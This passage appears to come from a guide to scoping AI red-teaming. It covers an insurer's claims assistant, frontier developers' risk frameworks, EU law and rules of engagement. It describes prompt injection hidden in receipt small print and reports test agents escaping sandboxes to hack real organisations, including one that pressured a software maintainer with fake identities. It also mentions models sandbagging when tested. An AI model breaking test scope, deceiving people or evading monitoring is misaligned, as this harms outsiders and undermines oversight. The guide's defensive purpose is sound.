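OWASP's 2025 guide has a shorter lifecycle view, with three parts. During acquisition, a team checks where a model came from, scans it for malicious software and tries to bypass its safeguards. During experimentation and training, the team looks for weak software components and corrupted data. While the model is serving users, the team tests for attacks on the running system. This view is convenient for security staff because each part has specific technical tests. But it starts only at acquisition and leaves out retirement, so an insurer using only this view could miss both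 the web form and the backups.

### What a buyer should ask its supplier

The insurer rents its language model, so it gets involved after the developer has chosen the training data and decided when to add safety measures. The insurer can't change either decision. It can still take its own product through all seven stages, but it depends on the developer to disclose information about the model.

Before signing the contract, it should ask:

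- Which version did you test, for which harms and in which languages?
- How much notice will you give before replacing that version, and can we keep the old one in the meantime?
- Do you store our customers' emails or use them for training?
- Whom do we contact about a weakness, and how quickly will you respond?

The insurer can't answer the first question from a certificate or a statement that the model is safe. It needs the test methods and results, or at least a summary detailed enough to show gaps in the testing. A developer could have tested thoroughly for hate speech in English without checking how the model handles a Portuguese medical certificate.

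### When to reopen a scope

Changes after launch can make an old scope wrong, even if the team did everything well the first time. CMS lists the changes that call for a new impact assessment under ISO/IEC 42005, including changes in a system's intended use, its users, its operating environment and the law. For a red-teaming scope, the insurer could use these triggers:

| Event | Example | What to reopen |
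|---|---|---|
| A new model version | The developer replaces the rented model | Every result that depended on the model's answers |
| A new tool or data source | The assistant can now change bank details | The threat model, and any route by which an outsider could reach the tool |
| New users | The insurer starts selling policies in Poland | Tests of claims decisions and filters, now in Polish |
| An incident | A claims handler finds a payment to a stranger | The nearest scenario, and the reason earlier tests missed the problem |
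| A newly published attack | Researchers hide instructions in a document's title field | Whether the converter passes that field to the model |

The insurer has 40 tester-days a year for the claims assistant. If a full exercise takes 20, it can run only two a year, so it can't run one after every event. It should record which parts of the system each result depends on, so that it knows which tests to repeat. A new model version doesn't affect a test that sent requests straight to the payment tool, so that result remains valid. Tests of forged invoices depend on the filter, the converter and the model, so the insurer needs to repeat them if any of the three changes.

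Somebody has to notice the event, so the insurer could name one person to read the developer's release notes and follow new research on attacks. The scope also needs a fixed review date, because no single event marks gradual changes like the misread delay notices.

### An upgrade that invalidates a result

Suppose the insurer tested 20 photographed receipts with malicious small print, ten times each, and all 200 attacks failed. The developer now releases a new version of the model and will withdraw the old one in three months.

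When testers repeat the test with 300 malicious invoices on the new version, the fake travel agency gets paid twice, compared with six times before. When they repeat the receipt test, 18 of the 200 attempts succeed, all with the same three photographs. A team that repeated only the invoice test would conclude that the new version was safer and approve the upgrade.

The engineers find that the converter had been garbling the small print, which contained the hidden instructions. The old model ignored the instructions because it couldn't read them, so the original 200 failures were not evidence that it could resist the attack. The new model is better at reconstructing damaged text. This helps honest customers with crumpled receipts, but it also lets the model read the hidden instructions, which it sometimes follows.

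The change is real for those three photographs, which went from 0 successes in 30 attempts to 18 in 30. The share of a fraudster's receipts that would work is much less certain, because the testers tried only 20 designs.

The upgrade can also invalidate part of the scope. The insurer had left out instructions written in base64 because the old model couldn't decode them. If the new model can, that reason no longer applies, and rerunning the old tests wouldn't reveal the change. Testers should therefore check what a new version can do that the old one couldn't, and write tests for those abilities.

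The insurer can stay on the old version while engineers change the converter to discard very small text. They will need to test the change on genuine receipts too, since some shops print the date in tiny type. If the contract had allowed only a week's notice, the insurer might have had to send every photographed receipt to its claims handlers.

### What standards and law require

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. OWASP places red teaming under Map 5.1, which covers the likelihood and size of a system's possible impacts. Red teaming is therefore part of identifying risks as well as a final check on a finished product. OWASP also points to NIST's advice to consider the lifecycle stage, from design to decommissioning, when structuring an exercise.

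ISO/IEC 42005 is guidance too. According to CMS, organisations don't need certification under it but should assess a system during design, at deployment and after significant changes. A contract with a customer or business partner could still require an organisation to follow it.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to run a risk management process throughout each system's life and update it regularly. The process must cover known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in normal use and under foreseeable misuse, and take account of what the provider learns after the system goes on sale. Providers must also test the system before it goes on sale, using metrics and probability thresholds set in advance, so an acceptance threshold chosen after seeing the results wouldn't comply.

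These duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties.

The claims assistant may fall outside Article 9. The Act's list includes AI that assesses risks and sets prices for life and health insurance, whereas the assistant decides travel claims. The insurer should ask a lawyer to confirm this, then record the answer and the reason in the scope. If another department later wants to use the assistant's medical summaries to price health cover, the insurer would need to reopen the question before anyone builds the connection.

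## How frontier AI developers choose which severe risks to test

The travel insurer can work out what to test from what its assistant does, but the developer of the language model it rents can't, because other customers use the same model to write software, tutor children and summarise court cases. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the industry calls frontier models, therefore start from a few severe harms, usually biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and loss of control over AI systems. For each harm, the developer sets a capability threshold, the point at which its own policy requires stronger safeguards, and tests whether a new model has reached it.

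The insurer's tests measure how often its assistant fails, while tests for a dangerous ability measure the best the model can do. Testers therefore need to give the model many attempts at each task, since a single success shows that it has the ability. A failure is weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because the testers may have written poor prompts or the model may have detected the test and deliberately underperformed.

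### Three different lists

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is in its second version, dated April 2025. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework reached version 3.1 on 17 April 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+*. The three companies agree about weapons and automated research but not about much else:

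| Harm | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Two thresholds | Two thresholds | One critical level and a lower one, which also cover nuclear and radiological weapons |
| Cyberattack | Two thresholds | No threshold | One critical level |
| Automated AI research | Two thresholds | One threshold | Two critical levels |
| Loss of control | Under study, with no threshold | One threshold | A lower level for stealth and situational awareness |
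| Manipulation | Removed in 2025 | No threshold | One critical level, labelled exploratory |

A company may still test for a risk where the table shows a gap. Anthropic, for example, evaluates its models' hacking ability, but no result in that area automatically puts a model over a threshold in the company's policy.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI also studies research categories, including a model's ability to undermine safeguards, without setting thresholds for them.

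OpenAI sets two thresholds for each capability it tracks. A model reaches High if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical if it could create new ones. OpenAI runs automated evaluations and supplements them with slower work such as expert red teaming. An internal advisory group then reviews the evidence and makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who decide what to do.

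A model rated High needs safeguards before release. One rated Critical also needs them during development, because someone could steal it, or it could cause damage itself, before any customer has access.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what counts as sufficiently reducing a risk. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the clearer structure and the attention to misaligned models inside the company, but disputes that promise because the sections on safeguards generally don't state how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. Two managers could therefore both follow the framework and reach opposite decisions about the same safeguard.

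### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's policy originally had fixed levels of safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

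Anthropic's policy still contains some commitments to delay. If the company has clear evidence that it is the only developer that has, or will soon have, a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also says it may pause in other circumstances.

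The thresholds for weapons depend on who would be using the model. One covers models that significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons with catastrophic potential. The other covers models that a well-funded team could use to develop novel weapons, in place of a specialist it would otherwise have to recruit from a pool of a few hundred or so. A test with students would be relevant to the first threshold but would reveal little about the second.

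In 2024, Anthropic dropped prespecified evaluations because it judged that they could miss new risks or be overly cautious. Its experts now write an argument about the level of risk and choose evidence to support it. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the argument about misaligned models has eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that the threat modelling is sufficient. This approach makes it easier to see why each test matters, but it lets a developer choose its evidence after seeing some of the results.

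#### A threshold that no single test could settle

A model meets Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The company also meets the threshold if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress that probably comes from automating research.

For the second route, Anthropic must observe or expect two normal years of progress in one. Suppose computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year. Together they give a ninefold improvement, so two normal years give an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). Doubling the rate of progress therefore means an 81-fold improvement in one year, not an 18-fold one.

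The normal rate must be the faster of what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest progress it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. AI must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July, when it conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

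The August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in a private version of the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

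On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing to the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had published a safety report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which concluded with some uncertainty that this model had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the report covers a single model while the filing concerns the direction of the company's research. More thorough red teaming of Mythos 5.2 would not have settled the question about the company's research.

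Relying on forecasts lets a developer act before the acceleration is visible in finished models, but makes the decision harder for outsiders to check. The forecasts behind the November decision are not public. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers.

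For models past this threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It also wants its own testers to find more jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, who are paid to report them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that a version of this goal limited to filters for chemical and biological weapons was complete on 6 October 2026. Anthropic had compared an automated red-teaming system with several months of bug bounties. It set the goal in February, so the work was under way well before it declared the threshold met.

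### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind identifies a foreseeable path to severe harm, then defines a critical capability level as the minimum set of abilities someone would need to follow it. Rijo describes two additions that give earlier warning. An alert threshold sits just below each critical level, and a model that reaches it may cross the critical level before the next scheduled assessment. Tracked capability levels cover abilities that could cause significant but not severe harm.

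For AI research, a model reaches one critical level if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than the historical rate, and the other if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at a roughly comparable cost. For cyberattacks and weapons, testers assess how much the model adds to what attackers could do without any generative AI. This is stricter than comparing each model with the previous one, because each increase could be small while the total grew.

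Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a process that starts with threat modelling. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the company then assesses the critical and tracked levels, adds further fixed tests and brings in outside testers. Before reaching a conclusion, it also examines whether the model recognised the tests or deliberately underperformed.

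Safeguards depend on which threshold a model reaches. Version 3.1 raised the recommended security for models that reach the critical levels for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation, to protect those models from insiders and from attackers who don't work for a government. Developers can also limit who uses a model. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google initially withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public.

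### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is a useful test of how much a developer can decide in advance. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability for Astra, then an upcoming model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal evaluations and the views of experts.

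A model can reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks in two ways. One is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems, without human help. The other is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI treated the possibility that Astra could do either as enough reason to act, without claiming that it had done so. This is sensible when the evidence is preliminary and waiting could be dangerous.

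OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements. It restricted the model's access to networks and tools, tightened security around the model's files, and extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. The monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, and can trigger a security response that interrupts risky work.

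On 18 August, OpenAI announced further measures. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* linked them to both Astra and the July break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, which involved other OpenAI models. OpenAI had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI designed a new monitoring system to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity.

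OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September and restricted its strongest cyber features to a small group of testers. It began rolling out the model two days later.

| Decision | What OpenAI had settled beforehand | What it worked out in August and September |
|---|---|---|
| Test for hacking ability | Cybersecurity had been a tracked category since 2023 | Nothing |
| Decide whether Astra was Critical | A written definition | How much evidence was enough |
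| Pause work | A rule to halt development until it had specified safeguards for a Critical model | Which work could continue |
| Protect the model during development | A general duty to have safeguards at this stage | The specific controls and monitoring |
| Release it | A requirement to reduce the risk sufficiently | Which features to restrict, and who could use them |

Because OpenAI had set the scope in advance, it ran the right tests and had a reason to interrupt valuable work. But its framework required it to stop until it had a safety standard for Critical models, which it had not yet written. It then had to decide what was safe enough while a commercially important model was on hold.

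In 2023, nobody could have listed the right controls for Astra, so some improvisation was unavoidable. But when OpenAI's models reached High, the company could have specified which work would stop if they reached Critical, who could restart it and what evidence they would need. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework. By 18 November, it had published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes separate controls for research, internal use and public release.

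### What the EU requires

Article 55 of the EU AI Act makes some of this testing a legal duty. It applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models using state-of-the-art methods, and conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties fall on the model's developer, so an insurer that only rents the model doesn't have to test whether it could help someone develop bioweapons.

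The Act doesn't name the harms to test for. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply, and it sets out the scoping in more detail:

1. Identify the risks. Developers must always include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They also have to look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
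2. Write scenarios for each risk that describe how the model could cause the harm.
3. Analyse the risks, using tests of the model alongside other evidence. The tests must include some open-ended ones that look for unexpected behaviour.
4. Compare the results with acceptance criteria. Developers define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and decide which tiers are acceptable. They must leave a safety margin and go ahead only if the risk is acceptable.

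A developer that follows the Code must therefore assess manipulation even if its own framework omits this risk, as OpenAI's does. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the Code and California law, but kept the Preparedness Framework as its main document.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

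Developers still write their own acceptance criteria under the Code, so one may accept a risk that another would reject. But the Commission can ask for their reasons and run its own tests, which it could not do under a purely voluntary framework.

### Do developers test what they promised?

In 2024, Anthropic compared its practice with its policy and found several shortfalls, which its policy page still lists (Anthropic, 2026). One round of evaluations finished three days late. Some tests left out basic ways of getting the best performance from a model, such as taking the best of several attempts or having it reason step by step. In one area, the tests weren't designed to establish the safety margin the policy required.

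Anthropic judged that all of these lapses posed minimal risk. The late tests probably didn't matter much, but the weak prompting could have hidden a dangerous ability that the tests were meant to find. The company changed some of its practices and relaxed parts of the policy, for example by extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six. It now plans to commission an outside review about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

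Outsiders usually have to rely on the developer's published reports. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, praises Google for publishing a 217-page safety report but complains that many of the scores are impossible to interpret. Google also switched between two older models when making comparisons, so that Argon always came out ahead. A developer can report every test it promised and still leave readers unsure what the results mean.

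METR's review is stronger evidence than Anthropic's self-review because METR could examine private data and disagree publicly. But it covered one risk at one company, and neither review can show how often developers in general keep their promises.

### Severe harms and everyday ones

The best argument for concentrating on a short list of severe risks is that testing before release is most useful for harms that can't be corrected afterwards. If a model gives poor advice about a tenancy agreement, people will complain and the developer can improve the next version, but improving the next version would not undo a pandemic that a model had helped someone start.

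A short list of risks also makes good use of scarce experts. Few people can judge whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work, and they need time to design a realistic test. Tying a threshold to a launch decision gives these experts some influence over it, but developers would probably find reasons to ignore most thresholds if there were fifty.

Critics worry about what the list leaves out, such as common harms that add up, as the insurer's wrongful refusals do. If people had a billion conversations a day with a model, and one in a million contained medical advice that put someone in hospital, 1,000 people would be hospitalised every day. Bias and emotional dependence can also harm many people without causing a catastrophic event.

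OpenAI's criteria exclude some of these harms by design. A gradual harm may not qualify as immediate or irreversible, and a harm that nobody knows how to measure fails the requirement that risks be measurable, however large it is. The criteria can therefore direct developers' attention away from the risks they understand least.

The clearest dispute is over whether to test for persuasion. The first version of OpenAI's framework had a Critical threshold for a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025 because it judged that persuasion didn't meet its criteria for inclusion. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI now handles persuasion through usage policies and rules for the model's behaviour.

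In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi accepts that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society but argues that OpenAI should still track it. That seems right, at least for the original threshold. A model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything would be dangerous enough to count as a severe risk, even though ordinary advertising wouldn't.

Developers reply that the short list is only part of their safety work. Anthropic points to its usage policy and its research on effects on society, and Google points to its AI principles. After reading Google's reports on Argon, thezvi concluded that all three companies are controlling common problems increasingly well, while severe risks are growing because models are becoming more capable. If that is correct, moving many experts from testing for bioweapons risks to testing for rude replies would be a mistake.

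Developers generally give weaker guarantees about everyday harms than about severe risks. In Argon's model card, a 14-page document separate from the long safety report, Google stated that red-team results had met the required launch thresholds. Readers can't tell whether those thresholds were demanding without knowing what they were. Severe risks at least have published definitions and sometimes an outside reviewer.

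Developers should keep their short lists for deciding when to stop work, but also publish a few acceptance thresholds for common harms, such as dangerous medical advice. These tests would need many ordinary conversations but relatively few scarce specialists, so they needn't take much away from work on catastrophes. For harms that nobody has predicted, the Code's open-ended testing is a reasonable start if developers give testers enough time and act on what they find.

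## Authorization, test boundaries and stopping rules

Open-ended testing can find harms that nobody has predicted, but testers who follow every lead may end up in systems they are not authorized to access. Written rules of engagement, set before a test begins, guard against this. They cover which systems testers may attack, which methods, accounts and network connections they may use, when they may test, how they handle data, whom they call, when they stop and what they clean up afterwards.

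The rules also record authorization, which is permission from someone entitled to give it. Many countries treat breaking into a computer without permission as a crime, even if the intruder only wants to report a weakness. A tester who sends the claims assistant a malicious invoice does what a fraudster would do, so she needs a signed document showing that the travel insurer agreed to the test.

### Alarms, accounts and escalation

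A team can test the live system or a copy. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute, testing the live system can slow it down for customers and interfere with its defences. If the system learns from its users, malicious input could also damage it, so the team should find out beforehand how fully it can restore the system. Testing a copy avoids most of these problems but may give different results.

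In step 4 of the institute's method, the team asks for the accounts, access rights and logs it needs. Testers should have their own accounts, because a tester who borrows an engineer's login may reach records that no customer could, and the tester's actions will appear in the log under the engineer's name.

Tests also trigger security alerts. The institute suggests asking security staff to suppress some of them or exclude the test from monitoring, but a real attack during the test could then go unnoticed. Staff therefore need a quick way to tell a test from a real attack, which security teams call deconfliction. The insurer could give its on-call staff a list of the testers' email addresses and a phone number. Any label marking an email as a test should go in the mail log, where the assistant can't read it, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently. OWASP also emphasises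 integration with defensive operations in its new manual.

Step 5 covers escalation, meaning who is told about a problem and who decides what to do. The institute lets teams reuse a company's existing crisis procedure, but they must also agree on how much damage the test could do, when to stop or continue, and how to repair anything that breaks. The insurer's existing procedure probably names someone to call when payments fail, but is less likely to name the person who can end a test.

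### Systems that belong to someone else

The insurer can authorize testing only on systems it controls. The claims assistant also depends on the model's developer, a bank and, let's suppose, a cloud company that hosts the software. Each has its own terms of use, which the institute tells red teams to follow.

Breaking a supplier's terms could stop the live product. If testers send thousands of malicious prompts through the live assistant's account, the developer's abuse checks could suspend that account. At 40,000 conversations a month, about 1,300 customers a day would then have to wait for a claims handler. The insurer should get a separate account for the test and tell the developer what to expect. It should also ask early for any logs that only the developer can supply.

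Testers also need to consider suppliers' other customers, because they share the same service. The institute advises against flooding a commercial service with queries or sending even one query that uses an enormous amount of computing power. It also recommends telling every organisation the test could affect what the test will involve, when it will run and what impact it is likely to have.

Some third parties have no connection with the insurer. If a tester invents a travel agency for a forged invoice and a real agency has the same name, the assistant might email the real agency about a payment it never requested. Testers should check that their invented names, addresses and bank accounts don't belong to anyone.

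### One page of rules for the claims assistant

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Authorization | The heads of claims and IT sign these rules. Any change needs both signatures. |
| Permitted targets | The test copies of the mailbox, converter, document store, claims database, payment tool and human queue, and the rented model's answers through the test account |
| Off limits | The live assistant, the bank, the suppliers' own systems, and all real customers and travel agencies |
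| Methods | Misleading emails, malicious attachments and direct requests to the payment tool, at no more than ten a minute. No attempts to overload a service. |
| Accounts | 30 invented customers and two claims handlers. All accounts expire on the last day. |
| Data | Invented names, diagnoses and bank details only |
| Network access | The test copy can connect only to the model developer's service. A simulated bank answers payment requests. An engineer checks every component for other connections before each day's tests. |
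| Times | Weekdays from 9:00 to 17:00 for two weeks. Nothing runs unattended. |
| Logs | Every message, tool request and network connection, with the time and the tester's name, on a machine that the assistant can't reach |
| People to notify | On-call security staff, the claims supervisor, the model developer and the cloud host, one week ahead |
| Escalation | Testers call the test lead about anything unexpected. The lead calls the security desk about any contact with a live system, and the head of payments the same day about a serious weakness that customers may already face. |
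| Stopping conditions | A request to the real bank, a real customer's record, a message to an outsider, an unlisted network connection, or an alarm that nobody can explain within ten minutes |
| Restart | The head of IT decides in writing, once the team knows the cause |
| Clean-up | Delete test accounts, planted documents and any real data; cancel access keys; turn suppressed alerts back on; tell any outsider whom the test affected |

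Stopping conditions have to work as fast as the harm can grow. If someone accidentally connects the test copy to the real bank, a script that submits ten claims a minute could trigger 300 payments in half an hour, or 150,000 euros at 500 euros each. The copy should therefore shut itself down at its first request to the real bank, without waiting for a person to respond.

Testers shouldn't decide whether to restart a stopped test, because they will want to finish on schedule. The head of IT might also want that, but is responsible for the live systems too.

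### When the tested system leaves the scope

Rules of engagement bind the people who sign them, but not the AI agents being tested. In 2026, five organisations disclosed that agents had reached external systems during tests. The tests measured hacking ability, so the agents were instructed to attack a target. In the three best-documented cases, the agents also lacked some of the safeguards in the versions customers use.

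#### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were supposed to work alone and offline exchanged messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for a way to complete their tasks. The main break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI connected it to its own tests.

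The scope depended on the test environment being isolated. OpenAI had checked the environment, but a service that supplied software to the agents had its own internet connection and undiscovered flaws. Anything a tested agent can reach is part of the test boundary, including services that seem to be only supporting infrastructure.

OpenAI had several chances to stop its tests. According to its technical report (OpenAI, 2026), staff traced an alarm on 27 June to an ExploitGym test, and on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage of the software service. OpenAI made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. Deconfliction worked in June, since staff correctly identified the source of the alarm, but activity from a known test can still cause harm.

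Poor communication also affected the decision to resume. In late May, another internal team had noticed the agents' messages and their forbidden internet access, but the leaders handling the July outage didn't understand the significance of this. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period leaves out the warnings in May and June, so the public has mainly OpenAI's own account of why it didn't act on them.

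Unsolved tasks made the problem worse. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the incident. Testers should check that each task has a permitted solution, and the scope should give agents a legitimate way to report that a task is impossible.

OpenAI has since tightened isolation and required monitoring for tests in which its more capable models use tools. It has also clarified who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. By contrast, the June test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. OpenAI estimates, in hindsight, that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

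#### Anthropic, Meta and Google

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. It began on 23 July and halted all its hacking tests that day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models had broken into three organisations during tests with Irregular, a company that builds and runs security evaluations. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

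Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with Irregular. In the most damaging case, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and the model got into a database containing several hundred rows of that company's data. Carefully checking every internet connection before the tests, or monitoring the tests live, could have revealed the mistake much sooner.

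Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. In a later assessment, Anthropic (2026) withdrew its strong claims about what the models had believed, because they had discounted considerable evidence that the internet was real. It also reported a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

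None of the prompts in the four incidents stated which systems were in scope. Anthropic tested whether such information would have helped by rerunning parts of the transcripts with changes. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead significantly less often when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorized. Claude Mythos 5 mostly carried on when Anthropic made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Testers should therefore write the scope into an agent's instructions, but they also need barriers that work when the agent ignores it.

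Outside partners must now meet Anthropic's requirements before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Anthropic has also improved its monitoring and added a test of whether a model stops when there is no permitted solution.

On 5 August, Meta said one of its models had hacked another company during a test, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for giving the model internet access. He also quotes a report, which Google confirmed, that Google's Gemini model had hacked three companies in May during a test run by Irregular.

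Three developers had thus hired the same company, and in its tests for each of them a model reached outsiders. A developer that hires a specialist still needs to check the boundary, because one supplier's mistake can affect all its customers. Before each series of tests, the developer could ask for a demonstration in which an engineer tries to contact a harmless outside address from every machine the model can use.

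#### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, deliberately gave agents internet access in a hacking exercise. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of the exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. UK AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm.

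Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35. These figures aren't dependable failure rates because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and files online that later agents found and used, and most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity.

UK AISI had opened the connection so that agents could download tools, and it assumed they would use it for little else. It had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit the judgement quickly enough as models improved. It also hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear to have no solution within the rules.

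General security monitoring detected the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, and staff ended every run within an hour. Detection was slow because the exercise had no monitoring of its own. UK AISI worked with GitHub, the website that hosted the project, to notify the users the agents had contacted and remove what they had left behind.

UK AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. It is adding finer network controls, live monitoring that can block actions, and checks that each task can be solved within the rules.

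### Realism against containment

Testing a system in the real world may reveal behavior that a sealed test would miss, but it may also harm people who never agreed to take part.

Supporters of open tests can point to UK AISI's findings. The institute says goal-directed deception of this kind was largely theoretical until recently, and a simulation with a few scripted characters might never have revealed it. Real attackers also have internet access, so a test without it could underestimate what a model can do and lead a developer to choose weak safeguards.

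Simulations can also be hard to interpret. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. But the newer models did so only after stating that their environment was simulated, which was true. On the real internet, they might have stopped, or they might have wrongly concluded that it was simulated too.

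The first reason to contain a test is to protect people outside it. The project's maintainer hadn't volunteered to defend it against a government test, and UK AISI acknowledges that the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow. If the maintainer had been tired or in a hurry, the code might have reached everyone who used the project.

Open tests can also be less realistic than they look. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with the standing instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. An open test with safeguards removed may show what a thief could do with a stolen model, but much less about what an ordinary customer would see. Internet access can also spoil the measurement, because an agent that finds an answer online hasn't shown that it could work the answer out.

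A sealed test can show that an agent breaks the rules without putting anyone outside the test at risk. In September, UK AISI (2026) reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models.

The choice depends on several conditions:

| Condition | Favours a sealed test | Favours a more open test |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Testers have switched them off | They work as they do for customers |
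| Possible harm | It is irreversible or falls on strangers | It is small and falls on people who agreed |
| Question | Can the model do this at all? | Do the product and its staff cope in real conditions? |
| Outside services | Testers can build a good copy | A copy would leave out what matters |
| Supervision | Nobody could stop the test in time | Someone is watching and can cut the connection |

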